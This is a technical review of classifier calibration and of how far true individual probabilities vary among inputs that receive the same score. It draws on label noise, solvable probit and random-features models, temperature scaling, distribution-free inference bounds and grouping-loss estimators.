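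Standard image datasets come close to this case. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) states that they contain essentially no label noise, so its experiments randomly swap labels between chosen pairs of classes. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) attributes the lack of noise to how people built the datasets. For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the organisers told labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. The paper models this as a rule that keeps an image only if all its labellers agree. Under this rule, an image's presence in the dataset is evidence that one class has a probability close to 1.

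*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) correctly objects that label noise is never exactly zero, because every dataset contains some wrong labels. But a few errors change the spread little. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, Q is 0.01 or 0.99, and the score still determines the spread, which at a calibrated score of 0.7 is 0.200 instead of 0.210.

Redefining the label makes more difference. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) notes that a single consensus label is the right target only if every other class has zero probability, and proposes using the distribution of many people's labels instead. Q then becomes the share of people who would call the image a cat. This share can take any value from 0 to 1, so V_Q is informative again, but about how people would label the image rather than what it shows.

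### Causes that the input leaves out

An ideal can also use more information than the input contains. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado introduce a latent state Z, which includes the recorded features and whatever else affects the outcome, such as a mutation that nobody tested for. They call Π = P(Y = 1 | Z) the objective chance. Applying their rule for nested sets of information once more splits the expected loss into four terms:

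E[loss] = E[d(S, C)] + E[d(C, Q)] + E[d(Q, Π)] + E[e(Π)].

The calibration loss and the grouping loss are unchanged. The third term comes from differences in probability between people with identical records, and the fourth is the noise that remains even for someone who knows Z. For the Brier score, these terms are E[(Q − Π)²] and E[Π(1 − Π)], which add up to the old irreducible loss, E[Q(1 − Q)].

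Suppose that half of the patients with a true risk of 0.2 carry an unrecorded mutation and have a chance of 0.4, while the rest have a chance of 0. Among all the patients with a score of 0.6, the four terms of the Brier score are then 0, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.06. The law of total variance gives the spread of the chances:

V_Π(s) = V_Q(s) + E[Var(Π | X) | S = s],

which is 0.18 in the example. Each addition to the information behind the ideal increases the spread or leaves it unchanged, and at the far end the ideal is the outcome itself.

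| Ideal prediction | Information behind it | Spread at a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score, C | The score | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal prediction, B | The training data and the patient's record | 0.04 |
| True probability, Q | The record and the true risk for every possible record | 0.16 |
| Objective chance, Π | The same, plus the unrecorded mutation | 0.18 |
| Outcome, Y | Whether the patient has cancer | 0.24 |

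A better training method could recover at most the first 0.04. Recovering the next 0.12 requires data from more patients, and the 0.02 after that requires a genetic test. The remaining 0.06 is noise only relative to this choice of Z, since another unrecorded cause could explain part of it.

### Does an individual have a true probability?

Philosophers disagree about whether adding causes in this way ever yields a probability that belongs to the patient. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys the main positions. Karl Popper held that a coin toss under given circumstances has a propensity to land heads, much as arsenic has a propensity to kill. David Lewis held that someone who learns only that the objective chance of an event is 0.6 should believe in it to degree 0.6. If such chances exist, one choice of Z is correct and V_Π is a fact about the world. But neither account provides a way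 to find the chance in a single case, and Dawid notes that in practice people use group frequencies instead.

Each person belongs to many groups, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his failure rate in other exams or the failure rate of other students in this one. Both are sensible, and they usually differ. According to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, critics have objected to single risk values for individuals on these grounds since 1866. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that practically every interpretation of probability has some version of the problem. Even if one group were the right one in principle, people might be unable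 to identify it.

Using everything known about the person does not settle which prediction is ideal. Dawid calls the resulting probability, if it exists, the "deep" risk. As the description of the person becomes more detailed, the group of people who match it shrinks until only that person is left, and Dawid sees no reason why the rate in the group should approach a fixed value along the way. Even for a coin toss, the probability of heads might be 0 or 1 given enough detail about the molecules in the coin, the thumb and the air.

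Dawid then reverses the approach and starts from forecasts for individuals. The forecasts must match the observed frequency in every group that someone could pick out using a fixed body of information, such as all Tuesdays after two days of rain. Two forecasters who use the same information and meet this requirement must agree more and more closely in the long run. The information therefore almost determines the risks, but only in the limit, and no method can guarantee forecasts that meet the requirement.

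If a second forecaster has more information, the "deeper" risks vary around the "shallower" ones. Among days with a shallow forecast of 0.4, the deeper forecasts average 0.4 but differ from day to day, and this variation is the conditional spread. Dawid writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!", but V_Q still makes sense on his view as long as X is information that people actually have. V_Π is of little use on this view, because the choice of unobserved causes is arbitrary.

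Höltgen goes further and argues that even a fixed description does not determine a probability, because two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of person. Casino odds look objective only because they rarely change when someone learns more, though in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than those odds. On this account, V_Q measures how much one prediction method's outputs vary among cases to which another method gives the same score.

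How much this matters depends on the input. If X is an age group and one test result, thousands of patients share each value, and Q is close to an ordinary frequency once the population is fixed. If X includes a genome, no two patients share a value, and the frequency interpretation fails, as Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They propose a standard for forecasts that does not depend on knowing Q.

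### Forecasts that pass every available test

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the predicted probabilities. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no test in a given family can tell the two apart. Formally, for every test A in the family,

|P(A accepts a real case) − P(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε,

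where ε is a small tolerance. There are four levels of strictness. The board may see only the patients and outcomes, or also the prediction for each patient. At the third level it can query the predictor about any patient it likes, and at the fourth it can read the code.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires calibration overall and within each of many groups. A predictor can pass the tests at this level without being much more complex than they are. At the top two levels, the necessary complexity can grow much faster, under standard assumptions about which problems are computationally hard.

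The scores in the cancer example fail at the second level if the family includes a test that identifies the high-risk half. One such test accepts a case when the score is 0.6, the patient is in that half and the outcome is positive. Among patients with a score of 0.6, it accepts 50% of the real cases but only 30% of the simulated ones. If no test in the family distinguishes the halves, the score of 0.6 passes even though V_Q is 0.16.

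In the limiting case, half of the population is certain to have a positive outcome and the other half is certain not to, but no efficient algorithm can guess which half a person is in. V_Q at a score of 0.5 is then 0.25, even though no computationally feasible forecast is better than 0.5 for everyone. A more useful ideal for a forecaster with limited computing power is therefore a predictor that passes the tests, and the spread is the variance of that predictor's predictions within a level set. The same idea applies to long sums, which can pass as random under a family of quick tests but not under a family that includes the full calculation.

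This ideal is not unique, because different models can pass the same tests. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to correct two such models until they nearly agree. If the models disagree substantially about many people, the procedure finds a large group for which their average predictions differ. Suppose the averages are 0.7 and 0.3, and half of the group turns out positive. Both averages are wrong, and lowering the first model's predictions by 0.2 reduces its mean squared error on the group by 0.04. Every such correction lowers the error, so after a limited number of rounds the models agree about almost everyone.

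Roth and colleagues' corrections stop once the two models agree, which can happen well before either reaches Q, so the spread measured against their shared predictions can be smaller than V_Q. The guarantee of agreement also allows exceptions. If the models agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, someone in the other 1% still has two conflicting forecasts. Roth and colleagues suggest referring such cases to a panel of experts.

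## What do exactly solvable models show?

Synthetic data let a theorist calculate the spread exactly. A theorist who chooses the rule that generates the labels knows Q for every input, and in a few models can compute B as well. Clarté and colleagues first studied ordinary logistic regression on Gaussian inputs. In a second paper, they added a layer of random features, which imitates a neural network with more parameters than training examples. Both models are exactly solvable when the number of training examples n and the number of input dimensions d grow together at a fixed ratio. In that limit, quantities that would otherwise vary from one training set to the next converge to fixed values determined by a small set of equations.

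### The probit model

Each input x in the first model is a list of d independent normal numbers with variance 1/d. The true weights w\* are d independent standard normal numbers, so the weighted sum z = w\*·x has a variance of about 1. The label is positive when z plus some normal noise, with standard deviation τ, is above zero. This gives

Q = Φ(z/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Statisticians call this a probit model. If τ = 0, the input determines the label. If τ = 0.5, even someone who knows w\* misclassifies 14.8% of new inputs.

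Logistic regression fits weights ŵ by minimising the log-loss on the training set plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Its score is S = σ(ŵ·x), where σ is the sigmoid function, so ŵ·x is the log-odds of the score.

B averages Φ(w·x/τ) over all the weights w that the training data leave plausible. In high dimensions such an average usually takes a great deal of sampling. Clarté and colleagues prove that a much cheaper iterative algorithm, generalised approximate message passing, gives the correct B for almost every new input as d grows. Its result has a simple form:

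B = Φ(z_B / √(τ² + 1 − q_bo)),

where z_B is the weighted sum computed with the average plausible weights, w_B. The term 1 − q_bo is the variance of z that remains after seeing the training data. B therefore contains the uncertainty about the weights as if it were extra label noise.

### One Gaussian law for all three predictions

Q, B and S depend on the input only through the three sums z, z_B and z_S = ŵ·x. For a new input these sums are jointly normal with mean zero and the following covariances:

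| | z | z_B | z_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (true weights) | 1 | q_bo | m |
| z_B (Bayes-optimal) | q_bo | q_bo | m |
| z_S (logistic) | m | m | q_erm |

The entries are known as overlaps, because each is the inner product of two weight lists divided by d. For example, m measures how far the logistic weights agree with the true ones, and q_erm is the squared length of the logistic weights. ("Erm" stands for empirical risk minimisation, the general name for fitting a model by minimising its training loss.)

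The overlap m appears twice because, given the training data, the true weights are another draw from the plausible weights. On average, ŵ therefore overlaps with w\* exactly as much as with w_B. Physicists call this the Nishimori identity.

One combination of overlaps matters more than the rest:

a = m²/q_erm.

The squared correlation between z_S and z depends on the direction of the logistic weights but not on their length, and it equals 1 when the direction is exactly right. For B it is q_bo, which no method that uses the same training data can exceed.

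The test error follows from a. A label is the sign of z plus noise, which has variance 1 + τ², and the prediction is the sign of z_S. Two correlated normal variables have opposite signs with a probability of arccos(correlation)/π, so

test error = arccos(√(a/(1 + τ²)))/π.

Replacing a with q_bo gives the test error of B.

### The calibration error

Among inputs with a score of s, the sum z is normal with mean (m/q_erm) log(s/(1 − s)) and variance 1 − a. Averaging Φ over a normal variable gives Φ again, with the variances added:

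C = Φ( (m/q_erm) log(s/(1 − s)) / √T ), where T = τ² + 1 − a.

The calibration error is s − C. Repeating the calculation for B gives the same mean for z_B, a variance of q_bo − a, and a noise term of τ² + 1 − q_bo. The variance and noise term again add up to T, so the average of B is also C, and the calibration error is the same against either ideal. The spread depends on how T is divided between variation across inputs and noise, which differs between the two ideals.

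Logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident in this model. It is most overconfident when there are so few training examples that some set of weights perfectly separates the positive ones from the negative ones. For τ = 2, this happens below about 2.4 examples per dimension. The weights then grow without limit, and almost every score is close to 0 or 1. The rare inputs with a score of 0.75 lie so close to the boundary that only half of them are positive.

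In 2021, Bai, Mei, Wang and Xiong studied unpenalised logistic regression in the same limit. They generated labels with the classifier's own sigmoid function and found overconfidence that shrinks in proportion to d/n. Clarté and colleagues reproduce this rate numerically. With probit labels the error does not vanish, because the classifier's sigmoid has a slightly different shape from Φ. At τ = 0.5 and with unlimited data, the formula from Clarté and colleagues implies that about 73% of inputs with a score of 0.75 are positive, as are about 99.5% of those with a score of 0.99. The only score above 0.5 that exactly matches the proportion of positives is 0.937.

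In that limit, however, the logistic weights point in the right direction, so a = 1 and the spread is zero. Recalibration would turn the scores into the true probabilities. By contrast, B on a finite training set is perfectly calibrated at every score, but Q still varies around the score.

### A closed form for the spread

Clarté and colleagues plot the conditional variances, and their second paper gives V_B as an integral. In the probit model a closed form follows from imagining two labels drawn independently for the same input. Both are positive with probability Q², so E[Q² | S = s] is the probability that both are positive for a random input with score s. Each label is positive when z plus its own noise is above zero. Given the score, each of these sums has variance T, and they have z in common, which has variance 1 − a. Their correlation is therefore (1 − a)/T, and

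V = Φ₂(h, h; ρ) − Φ(h)²,

where h = Φ⁻¹(C), and Φ₂(h, h; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are both below h. The same formula covers both ideals:

- for V_Q, ρ = (1 − a)/T
- for V_B, ρ = (q_bo − a)/T

At a score of 0.5, symmetry makes C equal to 0.5 whatever the penalty, and the formula reduces to

V = arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The results in the extreme cases are as expected. Without label noise, ρ is 1 for Q and the spread reaches its upper limit, C(1 − C). If the logistic weights point in the same direction as w_B, then a = q_bo and V_B is zero.

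### Ten examples per dimension

Clarté and colleagues' main example has n/d = 10, τ = 0.5 and almost no penalty. They report test errors of 0.174 for logistic regression and 0.173 for B, or 0.1731 in a more precise caption. By the usual standard of accuracy, logistic regression is nearly perfect here. They do not give the overlaps or the size of the spread at a score of 0.5, but both follow from the test errors:

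- a = 1.25 × cos²(0.174π) = 0.912
- q_bo = 1.25 × cos²(0.1731π) = 0.915
- T = 0.25 + 1 − 0.912 = 0.338
- ρ = 0.088/0.338 = 0.26 for Q, and 0.003/0.338 = 0.009 for B
- V_Q(0.5) = arcsin(0.26)/(2π) = 0.042, a standard deviation of 0.20
- V_B(0.5) = arcsin(0.009)/(2π) = 0.0015, a standard deviation of 0.04

Rounding in the published test errors hardly affects the result for Q, but it matters a good deal for B, because q_bo − a is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. The standard deviation of B could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.05, and with the less precise figure of 0.173 it could reach almost 0.06. In every case it is far below the standard deviation of Q.

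At other scores the spread depends on C, the actual frequency of positives:

| Frequency of positives, C | Standard deviation of Q | Standard deviation of B | Largest possible for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

A standard deviation of 0.20 is large for anyone who relies on a single prediction, because about a third of the inputs with a score of 0.5 have a true probability below 0.28 or above 0.72.

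The average spread also has a closed form. Var(Q) is arcsin(1/(1 + τ²))/(2π), or 0.148, and Var(C) is arcsin(a/(1 + τ²))/(2π), or 0.130. Their difference, 0.017, is the grouping loss for the Brier score. After perfect recalibration, the logistic classifier would have a Brier score of 0.120, of which 0.102 is irreducible. Replacing it with B would lower the score by less than 0.001, so a better way of fitting the same data could remove very little of the grouping loss. Nearly all of the loss comes from having only ten examples per dimension.

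The spread of Q also depends on the amount of label noise. With five examples per dimension, Clarté and colleagues report test errors for B of 0.083, 0.198 and 0.402 at noise levels τ = 0, 0.5 and 2. Among inputs where B is 0.5, the formula gives standard deviations of Q of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.14. The noisiest problem has the highest test error and the smallest spread, because most of its true probabilities are close to 0.5.

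### Tuning the penalty

Practitioners rarely fit logistic regression without a penalty. As the penalty strength λ grows, the weights shrink and the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident. Practitioners usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out data and keeping the one with either the lowest log-loss or the fewest classification errors. Clarté and colleagues compare these two criteria.

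In most settings, tuning on the loss gives a clearly less overconfident classifier than tuning on the error. With many examples and noisy labels, the loss-tuned classifier is more overconfident, and with few examples it is slightly underconfident. The test errors are almost identical, differing by about 0.0001 at τ = 0.5. But at a score of 0.75 the loss-tuned classifier has a larger V_B, even where it is better calibrated. In those cases, an analyst who looks only at the calibration error would choose the classifier whose individual scores follow B less closely.

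The closed form shows why such a small difference in test error matters for V_B. At n/d = 10, a change of 0.0001 in test error changes a by about 0.00035. This is noticeable next to q_bo − a, which is only a few thousandths even without a penalty, but negligible next to 1 − a, which is about 0.09, and V_Q at a score of 0.5 changes by only about 0.3%. The trade-off therefore matters when comparing training methods, but in this example it barely affects how far a score is from the true probability.

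A third choice, for data with sigmoid labels, is λ = 1. The fitted weights are then the most plausible set given the correct prior and form of Q. This classifier is overconfident and has a larger ECE than either tuned one. Knowing how the data arose does not ensure calibration if the prediction uses one set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones.

### More parameters than examples

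Logistic regression has as many parameters as input dimensions, so the first model cannot show the effect of adding parameters to a classifier while the problem stays the same. The second model separates the two numbers by passing the input through p random features, each a fixed nonlinear function of a random weighted sum of the inputs, and training only the final layer by logistic regression. The labels follow a sigmoid of the true weighted sum with some added noise. In the main experiment, n/d is 2 and p/n varies. The problem is so noisy that the best possible test error is 0.332.

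With almost no penalty, the test error follows a double descent curve. It rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the classifier has just enough parameters to separate the training labels perfectly, and then falls again. The calibration error at a score of 0.75 also peaks there, at 0.25, so at the peak this score carries no information about the true probability. Beyond the threshold, adding parameters improves calibration with the number of examples fixed.

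Choosing the penalty that minimizes test error removes the peak in test error but not the peak in calibration error. Clarté and colleagues find that V_B also has a peak near the threshold that remains after tuning. They again find a trade-off, with worse-calibrated classifiers tending to have a smaller V_B.

Empirical Bayes, one of two Bayesian methods studied, averages predictions over many plausible final layers. It chooses λ by how well the model explains the training data, so it needs no held-out set. Of the practical methods, it is the best calibrated at every score examined, and its calibration curve has no peak. Its test error is almost equal to the loss-tuned classifier's, which is slightly higher than the error-tuned classifier's. It also requires sampling from a high-dimensional distribution.

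The Laplace approximation takes less computation. It places a normal distribution around the fitted weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss curves there, and averages the sigmoid over it. This always moves scores towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident classifier but harms a well-calibrated one, such as the loss-tuned classifier. In two less noisy settings with more data, the Laplace scores are underconfident when there are enough parameters. Clarté and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably control calibration.

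The Laplace approximation cannot reduce the spread in this model either. In high dimensions, the width of the distribution is the same for every input, so the Laplace score is an increasing function of the original score, and inputs with the same original score also have the same Laplace score.

### Why temperature scaling after tuning on error works best

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a number t, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. In the random-features model, it reduces the calibration error at a score of 0.75 to about 0.001 and removes the peak, whichever way λ was tuned. After scaling, V_B is smaller for the error-tuned classifier than for the loss-tuned one. Clarté and colleagues therefore recommend tuning λ on error and then applying temperature scaling. This gives the lowest test error among the practical methods, with good calibration and a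 small spread, and it also does well in their other two settings.

Temperature scaling divides the weights by t, which changes their length but not their direction. The overlaps m and q_erm become m/t and q_erm/t², so a = m²/q_erm stays the same. Once a classifier is calibrated, C equals the score, and V_Q at that score depends only on a and the label noise. A higher a means a lower spread and a lower test error, so the λ with the lowest test error gives the smallest V_Q at every calibrated score. For a given training set, q_bo is the same for every λ, so this λ also gives the smallest V_B. The trade-off between calibration and spread exists only when λ has to control both the direction and the length of the weights.

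V_B can still peak after temperature scaling because it depends on q_bo as well as a. Near the threshold, tuned logistic regression can fall further behind the best use of its features even as its test error decreases. With fixed label noise, V_Q depends only on a, so it has no such peak if the test error decreases steadily.

Comparing the spread at one fixed score before and after temperature scaling is misleading, because different inputs have that score each time. With t = 2, the inputs that score 0.75 after scaling are those that scored 0.9 before. Suppose that in the probit example with a = 0.912, an overconfident classifier gives a score of 0.75 to inputs of which 60% are positive. V_Q at 0.75 is then 0.040. After exact recalibration, the inputs with a score of 0.75 are a different group, of which 75% are positive, and V_Q at 0.75 is 0.028. This is almost a third lower, but the grouping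 loss has not changed, because each input still shares its score with the same inputs as before.

### Later theory

Work published in 2025 confirms the separation between direction and length under other assumptions. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, describe it as an angle. If θ is the angle between the fitted and the true weights, then cos²θ is the quantity a. Their calibrated predictor is

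E[σ(cos θ · u + sin θ · Z)],

where u is the classifier's weighted sum scaled to variance 1, Z is standard normal noise, and σ now stands for whatever function links the true weighted sum to Q. The worse the alignment, the more noise the formula adds and the closer the predictions move to the base rate. When the two lists of weights are perpendicular, everyone gets the base rate.

Li and Sur prove that no other function of the weighted sum is closer to Q than their predictor, in squared error, KL divergence or any other measure of the same family. Their predictor is the calibrated score C, so the grouping loss remains. They also show that Platt scaling, which is temperature scaling with an added intercept, converges to the same predictor when the labels follow a probit model and the held-out set is large.

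Unlike a calibration curve, the angle can be used to calculate the spread, V_Q, once the link function is known. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, Li and Sur estimated the inner product used to compute the angle as 0.436, against a true value of 0.453. The estimator was unstable on real inputs, so for those experiments they simulated the labels and used the true angle. With image features from a pretrained network, their method reduced the ECE from 0.124 to 0.020, compared with 0.056 for Platt scaling on 100 held-out labels and 0.026 on 500. These results support the Gaussian formula for C on realistic inputs, but the method cannot be used in this form when the true weights are unknown.

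Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, reach a similar conclusion for data from two Gaussian classes with different means. In their model, the test error and the refinement loss (grouping plus irreducible loss) depend only on how well the weights align with the ideal ones. The calibration loss vanishes when the length of the weights matches that alignment, which temperature scaling can achieve whenever the weights point at least roughly the right way. They also prove that, in high dimensions, different penalties minimise the calibration and refinement losses, so choosing a penalty by total loss is a compromise that is optimal for neither.

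*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to perfectly separable training data. It derives the limiting behaviour of a max-margin classifier's confidence, alongside the Bayes-optimal and true posterior probabilities.

### How far the results carry over

All these formulas require Gaussian inputs or features that behave like them. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because in high dimensions a weighted sum of many small independent terms is close to normal whatever the distribution of each term. Li and Sur obtain matching results with inputs that are uniform or take only two values. A few results in the random-features paper also lack a full proof. The formula behind the Laplace results is a conjecture that Clarté and colleagues checked numerically. The empirical Bayes results describe the output of the message-passing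 algorithm, which specialists expect to be exact but have not proved to be.

A more serious limitation is that the first layer of the random-features model stays fixed during training. Much of the performance of trained networks comes from the features they learn, and changing the features can alter which inputs share a score in ways that a fixed first layer cannot reproduce.

The close link between test error and spread is also special to these models. In the probit model, a classifier with the lowest possible test error has a = 1 and no spread. The classifiers that Perez-Lebel and colleagues constructed also have the lowest possible test error, but they still have a spread. The cases differ because Q in the solvable models depends on a single weighted sum, so any error in the direction of the weights also causes misclassifications.

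Experiments on real data suggest caution about tuning on classification error in particular. Berta and colleagues trained neural networks and boosted decision trees on 196 tabular datasets and compared several criteria for stopping training and choosing settings. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by accuracy often led to a poor log-loss even after temperature scaling. Choosing by the validation loss that remains after temperature scaling improved the result on most of them, though the benefit was less clear on small datasets. Like accuracy, that criterion ignores the length of the weights, but it uses the whole range of scores, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score is on.

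## Can the spread be estimated from data with one label per input?

Labels can give a lower bound on the spread at a score, but without further assumptions they cannot show that it is small, because very different true probabilities can produce the same data.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.5 to 1,000 patients, no two of whom have the same record, and about half of them have a disease. The true probability of disease might be 0.5 for every patient. Or it might be 0 or 1 for each possible record, with the two values assigned as if by tosses of a fair coin. In both cases the labels look like 1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, so no calculation can distinguish them. The spread is 0 in the first case and 0.25, the largest possible value, in the second.

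A second label for the same record would help, because two labels always agree if the true probability is 0 or 1 and agree only half the time if it is 0.5. Features can also help. If most patients with a true probability of 1 are over 60, the disease will be more common among older patients, and one label per patient is enough to show that. With one label per patient, the two cases are indistinguishable only when the true probabilities of 0 and 1 follow no pattern an analyst could find.

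### Limits on inference without assumptions

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, makes this argument precise. The paper considers methods that use labelled cases to produce an interval for the true probability that a new input has label 1. A method is distribution-free if its intervals contain this probability at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, whatever the population. The rate only has to hold on average over new inputs. Barber proves that if inputs never repeat, the intervals of a distribution-free method must also contain the new input's label, a 0 or a 1, at least that often.

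The proof replaces the real population with a long list of M inputs drawn from it. Each input on the list gets a fixed true probability of 0 or 1, chosen at random, with 1 as likely as a positive label was for that input in the real population. If n cases and one new case are drawn from the list, the probability that any input repeats is at most about n²/M, which is 0.001 for 1,000 cases and a list of a billion inputs. On the list, the new input's true probability equals its label, so a valid interval must contain the label 90% of the time. Apart from the rare repeats, samples from the list look exactly like real ones, so the method's intervals must also contain the label 90% of the time in the real population.

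Such intervals are wide. If every input has the same true probability q, with q at most 0.5, and the intervals may miss it with a probability of α, which is at most q, then their average length is at least

1 − α/(2q).

For 90% intervals, this minimum is 0.9 when q is 0.5 and 0.75 when q is 0.2. The average length is also at least 0.75 if the true probabilities vary between 0.2 and 0.8. The sample size does not appear in the formula, so more data of the same kind cannot lower the minimum. Barber also constructs intervals that come close to the minimum length when the true probabilities are easy to estimate. When the true probabilities are all 0.5, the shortest valid intervals are useless because they cover the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and are empty the rest of the time.

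According to Barber, a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer already had a closely related result, that a valid 90% interval can lie strictly between 0 and 1 at most 10% of the time. In *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*, Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov present a method that is still possible, the Venn probability machine. It sorts past cases into groups and places the new case in one of them. It calculates the frequency of positives in that group twice, once as if the new label were 0 and once as if it were 1, and uses the two frequencies as forecasts. With no features and k positives among n − 1 past labels, the forecasts are k/n and (k + 1)/n.

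Vovk and colleagues prove that these sets of forecasts are automatically calibrated at every sample size, which they say is impossible for a method that gives a single probability. In a test on 9,298 handwritten digits, the average interval for the probability of an error ran from 4.07% to 4.19%, and the actual error rate was 4.25%. The intervals can be this narrow because they describe groups of digits. There were only ten groups, so thousands of digits of varying legibility received nearly the same forecast.

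They also prove that some Venn machine's forecasts approach the true conditional probabilities Q as the data grow, whatever the population. This is compatible with Barber's result because the speed of the approach depends on the population, so no finite dataset can show that the forecasts are already close to Q.

Repeated inputs make the problem easier. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, count how many distinct inputs make up most of the population. If this number, M, is far larger than n², a sample of n cases contains almost no repeats and the intervals cannot shrink. If M is far smaller than n², the intervals can shrink, and their best possible length is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With 10,000 cases and a million equally common inputs, about 50 pairs of cases share an input. Those pairs carry information about the true probabilities even though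 99% of the inputs never appear in the sample. Knowing the exact distribution of the inputs does not change the limit, because the uncertainty is about how the labels depend on the inputs.

If an analyst knows that similar inputs have similar true probabilities, they can estimate Q without repeated labels by averaging the labels of nearby inputs. But when the only assumption is a limit on how fast Q can change, the error of the nearest-neighbour method that Barber describes shrinks as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of labelled inputs and d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the error takes about four million times as much data.

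The two-population argument also applies to the spread. In any population without repeats, replacing each true probability with a random 0 or 1, as in the proof, leaves the frequency of positives at each score unchanged and raises the spread to its maximum, C(1 − C). Without assumptions, therefore, no valid upper bound on the spread can be lower than C(1 − C), which a calibration curve already gives. The data can still provide a lower bound above zero. If 80% of the older patients at a score and 60% of the younger ones are positive, the true probabilities must average 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other, so they cannot all be equal.

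### Splitting a level set into regions

Perez-Lebel and colleagues turn this into an estimator. They divide each level set into regions of the input space, such as older and younger patients, and compare the frequency of positives in each region. If R is the region that contains the input, the law of total variance gives

V_Q(s) = Var(E[Q | S, R] | S = s) + E[Var(Q | S, R) | S = s].

The first term is the variance between regions, and the second is the average variance within them. Averaging over all scores gives

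grouping loss = explained part + residual part.

The explained part can be estimated from ordinary labels, because E[Q | S, R] is the frequency of positives among inputs with the same score and region. The residual part is unknown but cannot be negative, so the explained part is a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the same result for every proper scoring rule.

Suppose that half of the inputs with a score of 0.7 lie in a region where 60% are positive, and the other half in a region where 80% are. The explained part is

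½ × (0.6 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01.

The actual spread could be much larger. If every true probability were 0 or 1, the variances within the two regions would be 0.24 and 0.16, which average 0.20, and the spread would be 0.21. The data are consistent with any spread from 0.01 to 0.21.

The bound depends on how well the regions match the real differences in probability. In the cancer example, a split that completely separates the high-risk half from the low-risk half gives an explained part of 0.16, which is the whole spread. If one region is three quarters high-risk and the other is three quarters low-risk, the frequencies are 0.8 and 0.4, and the explained part is only 0.04. A split by day of birth would probably explain none of the spread.

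### Correcting for binning

Most classifiers give continuous scores, so few inputs share exactly the same score, and an analyst has to group similar scores into bins. This makes the grouping loss look larger than it is. A bin from 0.6 to 0.8 contains inputs with different true probabilities even if every score is exactly right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that

grouping loss of the binned scores = grouping loss + E[Var(C | bin)].

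The last term is the variance of the calibrated score within each bin. They estimate it by fitting a smooth calibration curve to the labels and calculating how much the curve varies within each bin. Subtracting this term from the explained part gives a lower bound on the original classifier's spread.

The correction is small for a calibrated classifier with enough bins. If the scores are spread evenly within N bins of equal width, the extra term is 1/(12N²), which is 0.021 for two bins and 0.0004 for fifteen. The term can be much larger for a badly miscalibrated classifier, because the frequency of positives may change steeply within a bin. Binning has the opposite effect on the calibration loss, making it look smaller, so the two errors partly cancel in the sum.

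The corrected bound can be slightly negative. Suppose the scores in a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 are exactly right and evenly spread, and the regions separate the lower half of the bin from the upper half. The average true probabilities in the two halves are 0.65 and 0.75, so the explained part is 0.0025. The variance of C across the whole bin is 0.0033, so the corrected bound is −0.0008.

### Correcting for small samples

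Frequencies in small regions differ by chance. If the true probability is 0.7 for every input, the frequency among 30 labels has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/30 = 0.007. A naive estimate that splits the level set into many regions of 30 labels will therefore be close to 0.007 on average, although the spread is zero. That is not much less than the 0.01 produced by a real difference between 0.6 and 0.8. With 12 labels per region, the estimate would be about 0.0175.

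Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract this noise. For a bin with n labels, of which a fraction ĉ are positive, and regions with n_j labels, of which a fraction μ̂_j are positive, their estimate of the explained part is

Σ_j (n_j/n)(μ̂_j − ĉ)² − [ Σ_j (n_j/n) μ̂_j(1 − μ̂_j)/(n_j − 1) − ĉ(1 − ĉ)/(n − 1) ].

The first sum is the naive estimate. The expression in square brackets is the amount noise is expected to add to it. We then average the results for all bins, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

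Suppose a bin has two regions with 30 labels each, and 18 labels are positive in one and 24 in the other. The naive estimate is 0.01. The correction is 0.0069 − 0.0036 = 0.0033, so the debiased estimate is 0.0067. This estimate is still uncertain. The two frequencies differ by only 0.2, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so a single bin of this size would not be convincing. The method becomes more reliable when it combines many bins and regions.

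A third source of error is the choice of regions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs in a bin at a threshold on one feature so that the labels in each part are as similar as possible. With enough features, a tree will always find a split that separates positives from negatives by luck. They therefore grow the tree on half of the data and calculate the frequencies on the other half, where a lucky split has no advantage.

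They tested the whole procedure on simulated data with a known grouping loss. With enough regions, the corrected bound came close to the true value, while the naive estimate was far too high. They recommend about 15 bins and around a dozen cases per region. With fewer cases, some regions end up with fewer than two labels, and the formula no longer works.

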